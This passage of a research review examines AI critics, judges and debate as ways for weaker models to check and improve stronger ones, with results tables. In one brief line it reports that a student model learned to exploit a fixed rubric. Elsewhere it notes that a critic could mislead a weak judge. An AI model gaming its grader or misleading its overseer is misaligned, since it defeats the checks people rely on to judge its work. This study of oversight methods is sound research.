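The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and nothing if the final answer was wrong. A critic that spoiled a right answer therefore lost only a fifth of the reward for fixing a wrong one. This critic became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but also spoiling more right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

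Xi and colleagues solved this in two stages. They first rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts on the student's answers. They then added a reward for correct revisions and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. With 7-billion-parameter models as both student and critic, accuracy on the MATH problem set rose from 45.7 per cent without a critic to 58.4 per cent with this one. With their version of CTRL, it reached 53.9 per cent.

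This experiment included a comparison with direct training, which Jin and colleagues left out. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the student instead of the critic, the student reached 49.8 per cent, or 52.4 per cent by majority vote over three answers. Using an answer key to train a critic can therefore improve results more than using it to train the student directly, at least when the student has learned to follow critiques, as this one had.

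The benefit shrank when the critic was much smaller than the student. The next table shows 7-billion-parameter critics advising a 72-billion-parameter student.

| Critic's training | MATH-500: score after revision | MATH-500: correct verdicts | TheoremQA: score after revision | TheoremQA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 79.1% | – | 21.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 79.2% | 80.2% | 21.6% | 23.0% |
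| CTRL | 79.4% | 79.4% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Two stages | 80.3% | 89.2% | 23.5% | 46.6% |

A critic that approved every answer would judge 79 per cent of the MATH-500 answers correctly, and 21 per cent of those on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems unlike those the critics were trained on. The imitation and CTRL critics scored so close to these figures that they must have approved nearly everything. They did not harm the stronger student, but they gave it almost no criticism to act on.

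The two-stage critic judged MATH-500 answers well, but its comments raised the student's accuracy by only 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. On TheoremQA, the critic would have been right more often if it had rejected every answer. Its comments still raised accuracy there by two points, possibly because a student that is usually wrong has few correct answers to spoil when told to try again.

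### When comments do harm

A poor critic can make a student model perform worse, even when the two are the same size. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models critiques from two judges, both built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. CompassJudger-2, the better judge, scored 63 per cent on JudgeBench, and RISE scored 40 per cent.

| Student | No critique | RISE's critiques | CompassJudger-2's critiques |
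|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

RISE's critiques lowered the scores of the two better students and barely changed the weakest student's. This fits the condition that a student with more right answers needs a higher ratio of fixes to breaks. The two critics scored 52 and 53 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, so knowledge alone does not explain why only one helped. But RISE was much worse at following instructions, which may have harmed its critiques as well as its verdicts.

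The harm also depends on how readily the student acts on advice. *Opera* (2026) tested a critic on AI agents working through long programming tasks. With its advice, stronger agents completed more tasks they would otherwise have failed, but also failed more they would otherwise have completed, possibly because they follow advice more readily, whether it is good or bad.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for a particular student. A comment earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the student acts on it, and that aspect of the work improves. The critic keeps training as the student improves, so that its advice stays within the student's ability. This resembles Patchan and Schunn's suggestion that weaker writers benefit from comments at their own level.

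Even the tone of a comment can matter. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had an AI auditor that didn't know the right answers comment on five models' reasoning about cause and effect. The criticism had the same content but was either polite or stern. After polite criticism, the models corrected 25 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 19 per cent of their right ones. After stern criticism, they corrected 31 per cent and abandoned 29 per cent, so stern criticism did less good overall. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models, abandoned more right answers under stern criticism but didn't correct any more wrong ones.

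In a separate maths test with wrong hints planted by the researchers, stern criticism worked better than polite criticism. But in published examples, the polite auditor invited the student to reconsider the wrong hint, so tone was not the only difference.

The auditor's results also show that detecting an error does not guarantee diagnosing or repairing it. The auditor caught most faulty reasoning but often misnamed the fault. Its diagnoses of a hidden common cause were right 86 per cent of the time, but its diagnoses of selection bias were right only 33 per cent of the time. The models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected, even when the auditor named the type of error and asked them to draw a diagram of the causes.

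### Who decides whether the critique helped

Without an answer key, researchers often use another AI model to judge whether a revision is better. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 judge the same responses to the questions about cause and effect. The table gives the number of answers that criticism corrected minus the number it made wrong, according to each judge.

| Student | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
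|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Criticism seems to have helped four of the five models when GPT-4o is the judge, but only one when GPT-5.2 is. Chang and Geng conclude that using a weaker judge can mask a model's tendency to give in to criticism. Their conclusion assumes that GPT-5.2's verdicts are correct, which is likely but not certain.

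Differences in strength may not fully explain why the judges disagreed. GPT-4o was also the default auditor in these experiments, and a judge that shares a critic's misconceptions will tend to approve revisions that follow the critic's advice. A stronger judge from the critic's own family could make the same mistake. The CodeContests results avoid this problem because a program runs the code, but the chat scores that Zhang and colleagues report rely on AI judges.

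## Experiments that give a weaker judge outside help

A judge that shares a critic's misconceptions may approve a revision that makes a correct answer wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the judge knowledge it lacks, in the form of a reference answer, a rubric, a set of tests or another model's criticism. Someone or something has to supply that knowledge, and the judge has to use it properly.

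### Reference answers

A judge that would give 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can still check a student's answer if its prompt contains the correct one, 2.5. It only has to compare the student's answer with the one in the prompt. Chen and colleagues leave this case out of their latent-solver model because the judge no longer has to work out the correct answer itself.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 new business and finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots. Analysts with finance degrees marked the answers. Five of the models then compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. They judged with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a correct reference that a person had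 written or edited.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Correct reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Correct reference |
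|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With no reference, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong, as the strict view predicts. A correct reference raised GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts on those questions from 0.28 to 0.80, close to its 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. The judges' own references helped only on questions they had got right. On questions they had got wrong, all five agreed with the analysts slightly less than they did without a reference, though each difference is within the margin of error.

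Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with references it wrote itself. Qwen2.5 7B with human references beat GPT-4o with its own when the judges marked answers one at a time (0.63 against 0.52), but lost when they compared pairs (0.56 against 0.64). The analysts also saw the human references while marking, so a judge with the same reference would tend to agree with the analysts even if the reference was wrong.

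GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human reference, and 0.21 with one that a person had deliberately made wrong. GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as human references (0.61) once people had confirmed that they were correct. So a person may only need to check the reference answer, which is often easier than writing it.

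A judge must also accept a reference that contradicts its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced true references with false ones of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's, and had 13 judges grade answers against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent.

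A judge that rejects an absurd key may also reject a true one if the facts have changed since its training. Ordinary ignorance seems less of a problem. In the same experiments, where a judge's own answer was wrong, it graded about as accurately by the true key as by one that matched its mistake.

References suit questions with a single right answer. For a summary, the judge needs the original text instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious reply approved it all three times. When it was also shown the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range.

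On one set of such tasks, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Paying more than ten times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing source. But when the researchers put a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82 per cent of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. Two good summaries can include different facts, so the judge may have treated harmless differences as errors.

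### Rubrics

Whoever writes a rubric has to know what good work contains but does not need to know the answer to each question. The judge still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether a rubric helps judges evaluate research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports. They planted one fault in a report or in the record of an agent's reasoning, and two annotators checked each change. Judges scored the original and the faulty version separately, and succeeded only if they scored the original higher. The table gives the judges' success rates in per cent, first without a rubric and then with one.

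| Judge | Report, scored whole | Report, scored in parts | Reasoning, scored whole | Reasoning, scored in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 → 14.5 | 25.4 → 34.0 | 3.6 → 0.7 | 25.7 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 39.5 | 37.6 → 45.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.3 → 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 55.3 | 22.9 → 37.1 | 56.4 → 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 → 32.5 | 23.2 → 56.9 | 25.0 → 24.1 | 55.7 → 55.4 |

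The rubric helped every judge score reports. When judges scored reasoning, it clearly helped only GPT-5.4, and only when GPT-5.4 scored the whole record at once. It made the two Qwen models worse at scoring individual steps. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that a rubric replaces one decision with several, each requiring the judge to trace evidence through a long record, and that this is too much for a weak judge.

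Some of the gain on reports may come from having fewer ties, which counted as failures. The rubric score averages several marks, so it produces fewer ties than a single overall mark. But the same averaging did little for reasoning, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's grades and an expert's from 0.20 to 0.63. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt that asked for quality scores without the rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference. Even with the rubric, the AI judge fell short of human graders, who used it and reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert.

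A rubric may help partly by preventing needless criticism. Kumar and colleagues varied what the judge saw and found that stating the requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer. All of the improvement in finding real errors came from providing the source text. A rubric may therefore lower a critic's break rate without raising its fix rate.

Judges given the same rubric can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models repeated 56 per cent of another judge's errors on a medical test, compared with the 28 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

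Training on rubric scores has had mixed results too. Plesner and colleagues found that it helped or harmed the student depending on the judge, and in Motwani and colleagues' work, the student learned to exploit a fixed rubric.

### Executable tests

A program can test a student's median function without understanding medians, but whoever wrote the tests had to know the right medians and think to include lists of even length. If the writer believed that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 was 3, the tests would fail every correct function, and a student trained on them would learn the writer's mistake.

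In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) audited BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks. Its tests reportedly cover 99 per cent of the branches in the code, but the audit flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. The most common problem was ambiguous instructions (552 cases), followed by broken tests (358) and tests that a trivial program could pass (243).

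The instructions for one task specified a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test required nine. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

AI models did most of the audit. They found nine of ten problems that users had already reported, but the researchers did little to measure how many of the other flags were false alarms. The examples still show how a test can fail correct work. In an earlier experiment on the unrevised tasks, judges who heard a debate appeared to approve 90 per cent of wrong programs, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the tasks and tests.

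Tests can also supply comments, since a list of failed checks shows the student where the work falls short. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that had to satisfy stated constraints, and a program counted how many each version met. The first answers met 84 per cent. Revised answers met 90 per cent when the model received an exact list of the failures, 87 per cent when it was only told to revise, and 70 per cent when it received comments from a judge that had not seen the task. Comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm, so access to the full instructions may matter more for a critic than greater ability.

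### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a limited judge to supervise more capable systems. Models argue about an answer, and the judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the judge could not see a passage needed to answer the question, because the debaters could quote from it. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on maths, coding, logic and other tasks. They found smaller gains over consultancy, in which one model defends an answer unopposed.

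Elasky and colleagues returned to the harder case, in which the judge can see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each pairing, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker model was the judge. The proposer wrote an answer, the critic chose whether to agree with it, and both argued their positions over two rounds. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. They compared this debate with consultancy and with shorter formats in which the judge saw only the answer, or the answer and the critic's opening statement.

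The table shows the change in macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
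|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

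In the pairings where debate helped, it did so mainly by making the judge approve fewer wrong answers. The critic in those pairings was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it could add nothing useful. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A second model defending its own answer was no substitute for a critic in the two code pairings where the researchers tried it.

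Debate also helped less when the judge did better without it. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved under consultancy, and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Under the original prompt, replacing this judge with the 122-billion-parameter model reduced the advantage to 3.3 points. The small judge scored 0.83 with debate, and the large one scored 0.81 without it, so adding a critic helped about as much as switching to the larger judge.

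In the three pairings where debate helped, a judge that had read the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly, without a separate judge. A separate judge is useful if the critic might mislead. However, these critics were not rewarded in training for winning arguments, so the experiment does not test how well the judge would resist a dishonest one.

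The puzzles are also some evidence against the strict view. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 per cent of them, which gives an AUC of 0.56 under the latent-solver formula, but its error rates when it saw only the answer imply an AUC of about 0.74. Pooling easy and hard puzzles may inflate the higher figure, but the judge could also test a proposed rule against the examples without having to find the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 shows no such advantage, with an AUC of about 0.62 where the formula gives 0.64.

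Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts and did not train a student on them. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the improvement in the Qwen3.5-35B judge's verdicts would let a student as accurate as the debater learn about one and a half times as fast. This estimate does not account for the risk that training will reinforce wrong answers that the judge consistently approves.

### Checking an answer or accepting its framing

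The judges' written reasoning helps explain why debate worked for some judges and not others. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with $n$ points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, then found an untried input that made the program fail.

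In another problem, the gpt-oss-20B judge rejected a correct criticism. The critic observed that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the code had a special case for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

Elasky and colleagues describe a common failure they call "frame inheritance", in which the judge accepts the proposer's rule or account of the task and checks the answer against that instead of the task itself. On the puzzles, this happened in 89 to 100 per cent of wrong approvals, depending on the judge and format. On code, it accounted for 9 to 51 per cent of the Qwen3.5-35B judge's wrong approvals. In 92 to 100 per cent of their wrong approvals, the two weaker code judges instead repeated a participant's claim as if that were a check.

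A critic can lead a weak judge to stop checking. The gpt-oss-20B judge did its own checking in 67 per cent of correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16 per cent when it also saw the critic's opening.

Another model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' behaviour, and no person checked its labels. For code, it reviewed only about twenty transcripts for each type of verdict, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. With only five pairings, it is also hard to separate the effect of a habit of checking from that of general ability.

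### The skill a judge still needs

All four aids move the hardest part of judging to someone or something else. Preparing an aid can be slow, since each new question and reference in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour to write. The judge's remaining task can be quite simple. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the researchers marked answers with the official answers and the relevant legal documents beside them. The task then no longer required specialised legal expertise, and the two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Their agreement does not prove that a lawyer would have given the same marks.

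A judge with outside help sometimes does not need to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. Given the source text, it found 93 per cent of the errors in one set of answers, about as many as a large language model given the same text, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than guessing on summaries, where the wording differs more from the source.

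A judge still needs skill to compare an answer with a reference. Given the same correct references, the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested had kappas from 0.50 to 0.87 when comparing pairs of answers. Programs that chose the answer most similar to the reference reached 0.38 at best. In *Beyond Case Law*, an AI judge with the official answers rarely approved an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 15 per cent of the answers people accepted, partly because it penalised correct answers that left out detail.

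Reference answers and tests become scarce when a student can solve problems that no available expert can. A critic as strong as the student can still help a weaker judge by pointing to a specific fault, such as an input on which a program fails. The judge does not have to find the fault itself, but it must be able to follow the claim and check it, or it has to trust the critic.
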